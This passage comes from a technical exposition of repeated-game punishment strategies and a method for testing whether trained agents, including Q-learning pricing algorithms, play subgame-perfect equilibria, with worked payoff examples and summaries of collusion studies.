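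In the contribution game, a plan can deter individuals from free-riding without deterring pairs. Under the plan with a threshold of 1/7, three players punish a lone free-rider, but nobody punishes two players who free-ride together, so each of them earns 36 tokens instead of 32. The other two players could deter them by each spending 1 token on each free-rider. Each free-rider would then lose 6 tokens, more than the 4 they gained by free-riding. Each punisher would still pay 2 tokens, so the threshold would stay at 1/7. Three players who free-ride together need no punishment, because each would earn only 28 tokens.

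An experimenter can test this theory by making two players deviate at the same time. A punishment that hurts all players alike should collapse, while one that singles out one of the two should go ahead. The prediction is weaker for agents that cannot communicate, although a group may also form by imitation, as in the thermostat example.

### Mistakes

If two grim-trigger players each make the wrong move by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average, and mutual defection follows. Other strategies recover from such accidents. Two cooperating players earn a combined 80 points a round, and the table shows how much they lose after one accidental defection if there is no second.

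| Both players use | After the accident | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation continues | 18 |
| One-round penance | One round of penance, then cooperation | 36 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 48 |
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting | 18 in every round |
| Grim trigger | Mutual defection forever | 18, then 30 in every round |

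The pair loses fewer points with penance than with win-stay-lose-shift, and penance also compensates the victim. Over the two rounds, the player who slipped and the victim each get 62 points.

Accidents hurt grim-trigger players more when the game is likely to last longer. At δ = 3/4, accidents in 1% of moves lower a grim-trigger player's expected total from 160 to about 156. At δ = 0.99, they lower the player's average payoff from 40 to about 30, while players who use penance or win-stay-lose-shift still average more than 39.

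However, players can exploit forgiveness because a deliberate defection looks just like an accident. Always cooperating minimizes the payoff lost after an accident, but it deters nobody. Penance and win-stay-lose-shift avoid this problem if δ is high enough. Their punishments are brief, but a deliberate defector still loses more from them than it gains by defecting.

Grim trigger can remain an equilibrium when players make mistakes. With accidents in 1% of moves and δ = 3/4, a player who deliberately defects against a grim-trigger partner expects about 125 points instead of 156. Grim trigger also survives the vanishingly rare mistakes in Selten's 1975 refinement. Mistakes make forgiving strategies more profitable, which matters if a learning process or a designer picks strategies by what they earn. Agents selected in a noisy environment should return to cooperation within a few rounds of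 one forced defection, but still punish a partner who keeps defecting.

### Beliefs that nobody has tested

The theories so far assume that players know how others would respond to a deviation. Players who have never seen a deviation may be wrong about this. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows such mistakes. Each player plays a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes. A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about what others would do in situations that never arise.

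For example, suppose two players always cooperate, whatever the other does, and each mistakenly believes the other is playing grim trigger. At δ = 3/4, each expects to lose by defecting, so neither does, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. In fact, either could defect forever and collect 200 points instead of 160. If an experimenter forces one of them to defect, the other will go on cooperating.

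Such a mistake can last because testing the belief is risky. At δ = 3/4, a player who tries defecting gains 40 points if the partner turns out to be harmless and loses 35 if the partner really plays grim trigger. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the player thinks the partner is at least 47% likely to be harmless. This threshold is 1 − 0.4/δ, which rises towards 60% as δ approaches 1, so more patient players have less reason to test this particular belief.

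With two players, mistaken beliefs often lead to the same visible behaviour as some Nash equilibrium, in this case the one in which both players use grim trigger. With three or more, two players can hold contradictory beliefs about how a third would respond, and they may then behave in ways that no Nash equilibrium allows.

A theory that allows any response to a deviation cannot predict how agents will respond to the first one. But if agents keep learning, repeated deviations should correct their beliefs and so change their behaviour. In the example, a player who has been forced to defect and has met no retaliation should start to defect on purpose. The concept also changes how to interpret a missing punishment, because an agent that never met a defector in training had no reason to learn a response to one.

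### Threats fixed in advance

Subgame perfection assumes that players can reconsider at every point. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up that freedom. In the entry game, an incumbent that visibly binds itself to start a price war if the newcomer enters keeps the newcomer out and earns 300, instead of the 50 it would get by sharing the market. If the newcomer enters anyway, the incumbent earns 0 and regrets the commitment.

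The commitment gives the incumbent a higher average payoff than sharing as long as the chance that the newcomer enters anyway is below 5/6. To deter entry, the commitment must be visible and irrevocable before the newcomer chooses.

An agent bound in this way carries out the threat even when holding back would give it a higher payoff, including in a known last round. This would count as unprofitable punishment, but whether it is also irrational depends on when the agent made its choice.

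### The chain-store paradox and reputation

Most players have no way to bind themselves, but a player who meets many opponents may get the same effect from a reputation. Selten examined this possibility in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible newcomer in each, one after another. With the payoffs of the entry game, the chain earns 20 × 50 = 1,000 if it shares every market. If fighting in the first three towns scared off the other 17 newcomers, it would earn 17 × 300 = 5,100.

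Backward induction from the last town rules this out, so the chain shares every market. Selten accepted the logic but found it unconvincing as a guide to behaviour, and said that in the chain's place he would fight in the early towns.

*Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the inductive argument fails if there is no last period. Suppose that newcomers stay out as long as the chain has never shared a market, and always enter once it has. If a newcomer enters by mistake, fighting earns the chain nothing in this town and 300 in every later one, while sharing earns it 50 in this town and every later one. Fighting is then credible when δ ≥ 1/6.

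In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a chain can deter newcomers even with a known last town if they think there is a small chance that it is "tough" and always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, since sharing would reveal that it is not tough. A newcomer gains 40 if the chain shares and loses 10 if it fights, so it stays out when it thinks the probability of a fight is above 0.8. In the last town only a tough chain fights, so deterrence there requires an 80% chance that the chain is tough. With two towns left, the required chance is 0.8² = 64%, because an ordinary chain will sometimes fight too. With 20 towns left, it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

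Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson applied the same idea to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. If self-interested players each think the other might be playing tit-for-tat, they may cooperate until shortly before the end.

These results depend on what kind of odd player people have in mind, and by Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, described earlier, a theorist can get almost any outcome by choosing the right kind. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) gives a partial answer for two-player games with a common interest, meaning that one outcome is better for both players than any other. Each player thinks the other might follow a fixed strategy that remembers only a limited number of past rounds. The repeated game then has equilibria without randomisation, and all of them give both players close to the best possible payoff. The theorist therefore does not have to pick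 one special type, but the result does not cover social dilemmas, where each player does best by defecting against a cooperator.

Reputation theory predicts that an agent will retaliate at a loss while future opponents are watching, and will do so less as a known end approaches. It also predicts that if the experimenter forces the agent to give in once, the agent will stop retaliating, because it no longer has a reputation to protect.

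### Plans that others can read

Players who can see each other's plans can cooperate without a binding contract or a reputation. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considers players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. One program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 40 in a single round of the standard game. A player who submits anything else gets at most 25, so neither gains by switching. The program punishes a deviation in the same round, and its owner cannot call off the punishment.

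Requiring an exact copy makes cooperation fragile, since two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. Later designs respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Others simulate their opponent and copy its move, with a small chance of cooperating outright so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Even with these designs, visible plans only widen the range of possible equilibria, and two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium.

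The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument about people. If others can tell what kind of person you are, he argued, you do better as someone who cooperates with fellow cooperators, even when defecting would give you a higher payoff at the moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions him among those who think the game shows something important about morality.

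Some decision theories say that a rational agent should choose a whole policy and then stick to it. The best-known examples are updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, and functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares. An incumbent that reasons this way chooses the policy that does best, given that the newcomer may have predicted it. If the newcomer predicts well, a policy of fighting earns the incumbent 300 because the newcomer stays out, while a policy of sharing earns it 50. The incumbent therefore fights if a newcomer enters anyway, even though nothing forces it to.

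Critics answer that the newcomer is already in the market by then, so fighting loses 50 points and can't undo the entry. Defenders reply that an incumbent known to reason like the critics would face entry every time. This defence holds only if the newcomer's decision depends on the incumbent's policy. If the newcomer can't read or predict that policy, threatening to fight gains nothing, and the incumbent should share under these theories too. A test can therefore vary whether opponents can see an agent's plan. An agent that chooses policies should punish at a loss only when opponents can see its plan, while an agent with a taste for punishing unfairness may do so either way.

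### When both players commit

Commitment works badly when two players make incompatible threats. Suppose two players have to divide 100 points and get nothing if they can't agree. Each can either commit to taking 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible players split evenly, and a flexible player who meets a committed one accepts 40. If both commit, both get 0.

If one player can visibly commit first, the other does best to give in, so both have a reason to hurry, perhaps committing before they know what the other wants or has already done. If they choose at the same time and neither has a claim to go first, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 0.2. They then fail to agree 4% of the time, and each averages 48 points instead of 50. Greedier commitments do much more damage. If players commit to demanding 90, each does so with probability 0.8, they end up with nothing 64%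 of the time, and each averages only 18 points.

An experimenter who tests each agent only against a flexible partner would see none of this. Both agents would appear to have an effective threat, and the loss would occur only when they played each other.

### Predictions by observable response

Unless a row gives a different setting, the predictions in the table are for two agents who cooperate in the standard game until the experimenter makes one of them defect.

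| Prediction | Response to the deviation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both defect in every later round | Either agent returns to cooperation |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Both defect for one round, then cooperate | Only one agent defects in the next round |
| Tit-for-tat | The agents take turns defecting | Cooperation resumes without another deviation |
| Renegotiation, with one-round penance | The defector cooperates while its partner defects, then both cooperate | Both agents keep defecting although they can talk |
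| Joint deviations, in larger groups | Groups abandon punishments that hurt all members alike but carry out those that single out a member | Agents with identical interests keep up a punishment that harms them all |
| Selection under frequent mistakes | Cooperation returns within a few rounds, but repeated defection meets punishment | One defection ends cooperation for good |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Anything at first, then better responses as the agents learn | Learning agents keep acting on beliefs that experience has contradicted |
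| Reputation, in games with a known end | Costly retaliation early on and less near the end | Retaliation continues after the agent has visibly given in |
| Commitment or policy choice | The agent carries out a threat that its opponent could foresee, even at a loss in the last round | The agent drops the threat once carrying it out becomes costly |

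## How to test an agent for subgame-perfect play

Agents that cooperate in every round never show whether they would punish a defector, so the experimenter has to create a defection. The procedure below extends one that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, applied to pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error:

1. Choose a game in which players can punish, and work out the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium.
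2. Train the agents, freeze them so that they stop learning, and record how they normally play.
3. Force one agent to deviate, then release it, so that both agents follow their learned strategies again.
4. In each state, compare the value of following the learned strategy with the value of the best single departure.
5. Train a fresh opponent against one of the frozen agents, to see whether it can earn more than the agent's usual partner does.

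Forcing a deviation shows whether the agent punishes. Comparing the value of punishing with the value of not punishing shows whether the agent gains by it, and playing the agent against a fresh opponent shows whether anyone gains by cheating it.

### Choosing the game

The standard prisoner's dilemma is enough for testing withdrawal of cooperation, which can sustain cooperation in that game when δ is at least 0.4. The contribution game is more useful for testing costly punishment. At δ = 0.3, four players can sustain full contributions only if the game has a punishment stage. An experimenter can therefore train agents with and without that stage and compare the results, provided that the agents can see who punished.

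**Horizon.** The thresholds apply only if the game ends at random. A fixed last round gives a cleaner test for unprofitable punishment, but only if the agent knows it is the last. A reinforcement learner needs the number of remaining rounds as an input during training, or it will treat the last round like any other.

**Memory.** A tester has to check four states for an agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and 1,024 for one that remembers five. Short memory keeps the calculation small but limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent with one round of memory can't punish for exactly two rounds and then cooperate, because it can't tell the first round of mutual defection from the second.

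Agents that play the same opponents repeatedly may profit from punishing them. To remove that motive, the experimenter can draw new opponents every round and hide their identities, as in Fehr and Gächter's Stranger sessions.

**Price of punishment.** In the contribution game at δ = 0.3, a player who refuses to punish gives up 12 tokens in every later round, a loss worth 12 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 5.1 tokens now. A self-interested player should therefore pay 5 tokens to punish a free-rider but not 6. The experimenter can raise the price while keeping the damage to the free-rider the same, and record the price at which the agent stops punishing. A reinforcement learner needs a new training run for each price.

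### Freezing the agents and forcing a deviation

If the agents kept learning during the test, the experimenter couldn't tell a planned punishment from a newly learned response. Calvano and colleagues treated training as finished once each agent's preferred move in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Some of their pairs of agents settled into a repeating cycle of prices instead of a constant price. For these pairs, the researchers forced deviations from every point in the cycle and averaged the results.

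The experimenter overrides one agent's move for one round, making it deviate, while its partner plays normally. The agent then regains control immediately, so that the experimenter can see whether it accepts the punishment, fights back or carries on as if nothing had happened.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can deviate from cooperation in only one way. When players choose prices or contributions, they can deviate by different amounts, so the experimenter should try several. Calvano and colleagues tried every possible price cut, and also a deviation lasting five rounds.

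Longer deviations are needed to test agents that punish only after collecting evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyses such strategies for games in which players are supposed to randomise. The players group rounds into batches and, after each batch, test statistically whether everyone's moves fit the agreed probabilities. If someone's don't, punishment starts in the next batch. One forced defection might not trigger any response from such an agent, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it never punishes.

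### A worked score

Suppose the two frozen agents play tit-for-tat in the standard game at δ = 0.9. Mutual cooperation is then worth 40/0.1 = 400 points and mutual defection 25/0.1 = 250. If the agents take turns defecting, the one about to get 50 totals (50 + 12 × 0.9)/0.19 = 320, and the one about to get 12 totals (12 + 50 × 0.9)/0.19 = 300.

| What happened in the previous round | Tit-for-tat move | Following | Departing once | Result | Best possible total |
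|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 400 | 320 | Pass | 400 |
| Only the other defected | Defect (punish) | 320 | 400 | Fail | 400 |
| Only this agent defected | Cooperate (accept punishment) | 300 | 250 | Pass | 372 |
| Both defected | Defect | 250 | 300 | Fail | 372 |

The agents pass the test in two of the four states, so they are not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. An agent gives up 80 points by punishing a partner that has defected, and 50 points by not offering to cooperate after mutual defection.

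The last column shows the most an agent could earn if it could also choose every later move. Against a tit-for-tat partner that is about to defect, the best plan is to cooperate from now on, which earns 12 + 0.9 × 400 = 372. After its own lone defection, the agent passes the single-departure check but still earns 72 points less than it could, because one round later it punishes its partner for retaliating. The single-departure check is useful for finding the faulty instruction, and the gap from the best possible total measures how much the agent loses by following the whole strategy.

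Calvano and colleagues report this loss as a percentage. For the tit-for-tat agents it is 0%, 20%, 19% and 33% in the four states. If we check only the states that occur in normal play, we are testing for a Nash equilibrium, and these agents lose nothing. An average over all states (18% here) can also mislead, because it gives equal weight to situations that may be very unlikely. For example, a single forced defection never leads these agents to mutual defection. It is better to report the loss in each state separately.

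Two grim-trigger agents would pass the test in every state at this δ. After mutual cooperation, each agent earns 400 by following the strategy and 275 by deviating from it. In the other three states, each earns 250 by following it and 237 by deviating.

### Exact calculation or sampling

An experimenter who knows the rules of the game and can read the agents' strategies from a table can compute the values exactly. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) uses exact best responses to evaluate finished agents. During training, it uses learned approximations that do not require knowing the rules.

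For a large neural network or a language model, the experimenter usually has to estimate payoffs by sampling. The experimenter starts both agents from the same history many times, overrides the tested agent's next move in half the runs, and compares the average total payoffs of the two halves. At δ = 0.9, rounds after the 50th carry only about 0.5% of the total weight, so runs can be short. Discounting the payoffs is better than ending each run at random, because random endings alone would give the total from steady cooperation a standard deviation of roughly 380 points.

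Another approach is to estimate the agent's strategy and then calculate whether it is subgame-perfect. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) queried a language model 16 times in each state to estimate how it sets prices. That is enough to find the model's usual move, but a move it makes 10% of the time would be missed in about one state in five.

With sampled data, the experimenter must also decide in advance how large a loss counts as a failure. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that departures from equilibrium can be arbitrarily small, so a test without a fixed tolerance may never reliably detect them. A tolerance of 4 points, or 1% of the value of cooperation, would easily catch the tit-for-tat agents but would be too large to confirm that win-stay-lose-shift deters defection, since a defector loses only 3.5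 points against it at δ = 0.9.

### Did the agent punish, and did punishing pay?

The results for each state after a defection fall into four classes. "Paid" refers to the agent's total discounted payoff, given how its partner actually responds.

| | Punishing paid more | Withholding paid more |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent punished** | Credible punishment | Unprofitable punishment |
| **The agent did not punish** | Missed profitable punishment | Profitable restraint |

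If the two totals are equal, either move is consistent with subgame perfection.

Grim trigger is an example of credible punishment, and tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 is an example of unprofitable punishment. An agent misses a profitable punishment if it keeps cooperating with a partner that will defect forever, since it gets 12 a round instead of 25. An agent that forgives a tit-for-tat partner after one defection shows profitable restraint, because its discounted total is 400 instead of 320. Whether this restraint also counts as a missing punishment depends on which equilibrium the experimenter set out to test.

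In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects after a defection may simply defect often, so the experimenter should compare how often it defects then with how often it defects after mutual cooperation. If the game has a separate punishment action, the experimenter should compare how much the agent spends on punishing non-contributors with how much it spends on punishing contributors.

An agent may also fail to punish because it has had too little practice, so the training log should record how often the agent visited each state. Calvano and colleagues' main example used enough random exploration for each agent to try every move in every state about 20 times by chance alone.

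### Why a drop in cooperation is not enough

After a forced deviation, cooperation often falls for a few rounds and then recovers, which resembles punishment followed by forgiveness. This pattern doesn't establish a credible threat, because an agent may retaliate even when doing so lowers its total payoff, as the tit-for-tat agents did.

The drop may not involve retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pairs of pricing agents that could see only their own past prices. When he forced one agent to cut its price, the other could not detect the cut and kept its price high. The deviating agent then cut its price further for a few rounds before returning to the old level. Its profit rose during the deviation and fell afterwards, as it would have if a rival had punished it.

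Courthoud traces this self-punishment to the way the agents learn. Late in training, an agent rarely explores twice in a row, so after trying a price cut it almost always sets the low price it has already learned to set next, and the cut looks unprofitable. An experimenter who looked only at average prices would mistake this for a threat, so each agent's moves have to be recorded separately.

Agents may also react to any unfamiliar situation, whether or not somebody cheated. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. Calvano and colleagues point out that both of their agents cut prices further after a small forced cut. This is a good argument against a simple drift back to the system's resting point, but an agent that sets a low price in every unfamiliar state would produce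 the same pattern.

### Training a fresh opponent

Comparing values state by state shows whether the agent follows its own interests. To find out whether others can take advantage of it, the experimenter can freeze the agent and train a new opponent only to earn as much as possible against it. This is easier than the original training because the agent no longer changes. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an AI player for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, a small network was enough for this opponent. It won about 1 unit a round against a version of the player from early in training, but only about 0.25 against later versions.

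Courthoud used this method on pairs of pricing agents that had learned to charge high prices. He froze one agent and made the other explore again from scratch. The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy, whether the agents could see each other's prices or only their own. As a control, he retrained an agent against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and it found nothing better than charging that price too.

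Courthoud proposes retraining as a test for collusion, arguing that only colluding agents are exploitable. However, a well-designed cartel would go undetected. If two firms play grim trigger and are patient enough, a fresh opponent can do no better than cooperate, so retraining finds no profitable deviation. The test detects agents that charge high prices without adequately deterring undercutting, whether they learned a flawed threat or no threat at all.

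If a fresh opponent earns more than the usual partner from the same starting point, the partner wasn't playing a best response, so the original pair was not even in a Nash equilibrium. The comparison should use discounted totals, because early losses may outweigh the new opponent's higher profits at the end of retraining.

If the fresh opponent fails to exploit the agent, the experimenter learns less, because the opponent may not have trained for long enough. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found that trained opponents came close to the exact best response in small games and also learned to exploit strong agents in games too large for exact calculation. But a trained opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on what a perfect one could win. And even a perfect opponent's failure wouldn't show that the agent's threats are credible. *Learning to Play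 No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that weak players could be hard to exploit if they all made moves fixed in advance and united against anyone who deviated.

Luo and colleagues scored pricing agents by how well they did with their training partner and how well they did against an exact best response. In their prisoner's dilemma example, tit-for-tat does well on both scores because the best response to it is to cooperate, even though its punishment is not credible. They found that some pricing agents cooperated robustly even with a best-responding opponent, but found no evidence of credible threats between trained pairs.

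Whether win-stay-lose-shift is exploitable depends on the payoffs. It is exploitable in Luo and colleagues' example, but in the standard game at δ = 0.9, always defecting against it earns about 382 points, less than the 400 earned by cooperating.

### Controls

An agent that can't remember the previous round can't respond to a defection, so threats can't explain cooperation between such agents. If they cooperate as much as agents with memory, they have probably failed to learn that defecting earns a higher reward.

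The way agents explore can cause this failure. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, trained pricing agents without memory using two methods of exploration. Agents that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest price above cost. The other agents started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn, and tried each price until its estimate came down. These agents ended up with high prices, even though no threat of punishment supported them.

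The control also shows the baseline score without cooperation, which may not be zero. In the 2020 study, agents could choose only from a grid of 15 prices. Rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid was alone enough to give them about 12% of the extra profit from full collusion.

One test is to train agents with a discount factor δ too low to sustain cooperation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, agents trained at δ = 0.2 should defect. For games with costly punishment, δ = 0 is the safest choice, because then no future gain can make up for the payoff an agent loses by punishing. The experimenter should also train agents at several intermediate values, since δ affects how quickly some algorithms take in new information as well as how much weight they give to future rewards. If agents cooperate when δ is below the threshold for cooperation, that is evidence against explaining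 their cooperation by threats. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ, so defection above the threshold is not evidence against that explanation.

In a contribution game, the experimenter could make the shared project fail for one round through no agent's fault, then compare the agents' response with their response to a free-rider who lowers their earnings by the same amount. If they punish just as much after the failure, they may be reacting to low earnings rather than to free-riding. Any such disturbance has to affect something the agents observe. For example, a frozen pricing agent that sees only past prices cannot react to a fall in demand.

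When players can't observe each other's intentions directly, even a player following a sound strategy will sometimes punish an innocent one. *Test-then-Punish* therefore requires false alarms to be rare. But if each batch has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 batches is 63%. The experimenter should work out how many false alarms the tested strategy allows before counting any as errors.

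**Harmless deviations.** If a group has settled on contributing 15 tokens each, the experimenter can force one member to contribute 20. If the others punish that member, they can't be responding to cheating. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that pricing algorithms started price wars after price rises as well as price cuts. This suggests that the agents are reacting to any change, although an equilibrium can include such behaviour. Grim trigger, for example, can punish departures in either direction. The experimenter can't run this control from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the only possible deviation is to defect.

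### People against a grim-trigger robot

When two people or two agents play each other, it is often hard to judge their choices, because the best choice for each depends on what they expect the other to do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) avoided this problem by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would play grim trigger. Participants did not have to choose among equilibria, and they had little reason to care about the computer's earnings.

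Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the cooperator got 15. Grim trigger's threshold for these payoffs is δ = 0.5, so people should always cooperate above it and always defect below it.

Each participant played 24 games, four at each of six continuation chances: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. The best plan was to cooperate in eight games and defect in 16, so cooperating in half of them would not match it by accident. Always cooperating and always defecting had the same expected earnings. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and in every round the screen showed what the computer was about to do.

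Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger over tit-for-tat because it makes mistakes easier to identify. Cooperating again after a defection is always an error against grim trigger, but against tit-for-tat it might be a sensible way to restore cooperation.

Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time. As δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the share who cooperated in the first round rose from about 10% to 76% among students and from 26% to 74% among online workers. But more than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting.

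Many participants also cooperated at first and then defected in what they seem to have guessed would be the last round. This was a mistake, because the chance that the game would continue was the same in every round. Participants made this mistake more often as they gained experience, while cooperation after defection became less common. Some guessed correctly by luck and earned more than the best plan would have earned them, so a test should score an agent's choices as well as its earnings.

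The design works equally well for AI agents, and the human results provide error rates for comparison. But because the computer never defects first, the design tests only how players respond to a credible threat, not whether they make credible threats themselves.

An experimenter could add that part with two computer opponents that each defect once without provocation. One then goes back to tit-for-tat, while the other defects forever, and the participant knows which is which. At δ = 0.9 and with the standard payoffs, the participant should forgive the tit-for-tat opponent, because forgiving earns the participant 400 points instead of 320. Against the other opponent, the participant should defect, because that earns 250 points instead of 237. A participant who always retaliates or always forgives will get one of the two wrong.

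## What Q-learning agents do after a deviation

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores what an agent learns in a table. Researchers can look up what the agent would do after a defection, even one that never happened in training, and so check directly whether each action the table prescribes is consistent with subgame-perfect play.

### Reading a strategy from a table

The table has a row for each state and a column for each move. Each entry is the agent's estimate of the total discounted payoff it will get if it makes that move now and the moves with the highest estimates afterwards. For a prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the table has four rows and two columns.

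After each round, the agent updates the entry for the move it has just made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × highest estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the agent gives to new information. Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, and an agent defects after mutual cooperation, a move it had valued at 300. It gets 50, and the highest estimate in the state it reaches is 260. The new information is worth 50 + 0.9 × 260 = 284, so the estimate falls to 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 284 = 297.6.

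The agent either makes the move with the highest estimate or explores by moving at random. In the experiments below, it explores almost all the time at first and hardly ever by the end. Its final strategy is to make the move with the highest estimate in each row.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it explores enough. Two Q-learners have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Once exploration fades, the agents also stop visiting most off-path states. Their estimates for those states stay as they were at the last visit, even if the partner has since changed its strategy. Subgame perfection is therefore hardest for the agents to achieve in off-path states, where their estimates are most out of date.

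### Pricing agents that punish price cuts

The 2020 pricing study by Calvano and colleagues was the first to document such punishment clearly. Two agents set prices for competing products, choosing from 15 prices ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous round, so it had 15 × 15 = 225 states. The main experiment had 1,000 sessions, each with a new pair of agents.

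After training, the agents earned on average 85% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. The researchers then calculated the best response to each agent's final strategy and compared it with what the partner actually did:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in a Nash equilibrium on path | 50.5% |
| Average loss from not playing a best response, on path | 0.2% |
| Average loss from not playing a best response, all 225 states | 1.8% |
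| Sessions in a subgame-perfect equilibrium | Very rare |

In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues report the share of states in which both agents play a best response. It never rises much above 30%, whichever learning rate and amount of exploration they test. Subgame perfection is a demanding standard because it requires best responses in all 225 states. If a pair had a 99% chance of playing best responses in each state, independently of the others, it would do so in all 225 only about 10% of the time.

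The agents nevertheless deterred price cuts well. When both had settled on a price of 1.78 and the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of about 13%, to roughly 1.54, which was still above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and the deviation cost the deviating agent 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

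Calvano and colleagues say this punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Two tables in the online appendix give slightly lower figures for the baseline experiment, 93.6% and 91.6%.

In 92% of sessions, the agents also returned to their usual prices from each of the 225 states, including those that no single price cut could have produced.

These agents resemble the tit-for-tat players described earlier, whose retaliation deters defection even though retaliating is not always in their interest. The average loss of 1.8% was about half the size of the entire penalty for a price cut, which was 3% to 4%. The sessions that reached a Nash equilibrium on path had the same average loss across all states, so their strategies were flawed off path.

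### Punishment or failure to compete?

Den Boer and colleagues reject the conclusion that these agents systematically learn to collude. They studied the same algorithm with only two prices, few enough to work out which pairs of strategies reward high prices and punish cuts. In their simulations, the agents did not reliably learn such pairs, even with different algorithm settings, and many of the high prices came from other strategies. They also showed that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut.

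On this view, the agents charge high prices because they failed to learn to compete. Den Boer and colleagues cite several studies that support this view. Abada and Lambin, for example, suggest that too little exploration produces outcomes that only look collusive. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that agents learned competitive prices when, after each round, they also updated their estimates for the prices they had not chosen.

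Three results from the original study are evidence against a general failure to learn as the explanation for high prices. Sessions where agents played a Nash equilibrium on path were as profitable as the rest, so high prices did not depend on agents overlooking a profitable price cut. Agents that had no memory and did not value the future earned less than 20% of the extra profit from collusion, and most of that came from rounding prices to the grid. Across learning settings, profits were higher where punishment was harsher (correlation 0.76), although better learning could have caused both.

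Another of their experiments supports the critics. When a third firm entered and left the market at random, about once every 1,000 rounds, the agents still earned 58% of the extra profit from collusion. But according to the appendix, punishment made a price cut unprofitable in only 43% of sessions. So in most sessions, an agent could have gained by cutting its price, and the threat of punishment cannot explain why it didn't.

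The two sides also partly address different questions. Den Boer and colleagues ask whether a firm would want to use Q-learning, since it needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down and a simple alternative can outperform it. That question matters to competition authorities, but it has less bearing on whether two trained agents deter each other from cutting prices, which Calvano and colleagues tested directly. The most reasonable reading is that some pairs of agents sustain high prices by punishment and others by mistake, in proportions that depend on the market and the training.

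### People and algorithms in the same dilemma

Researchers can check a strategy that covers 225 states, but they can hardly describe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with one round of memory has only 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, not counting its opening move, and most of the important ones have names. Kasberger and colleagues used this simpler game to compare Q-learners with people.

The researchers combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four values of δ (0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95), keeping the other payoffs at 50, 25 and 12. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained 1,000 pairs of agents, froze them and recorded 1,000 more rounds. They recruited 240 people for the four combinations of the two higher rewards and the two higher values of δ, and took the other human results from earlier experiments.

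The table shows how often each group cooperated, in per cent. Random exploration alone would visit each Q-table entry about 20 times in the baseline and about 1,000 times in the last column.

| δ | Reward | People | Algorithms, baseline | Algorithms, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | under 1 | 0 |
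| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

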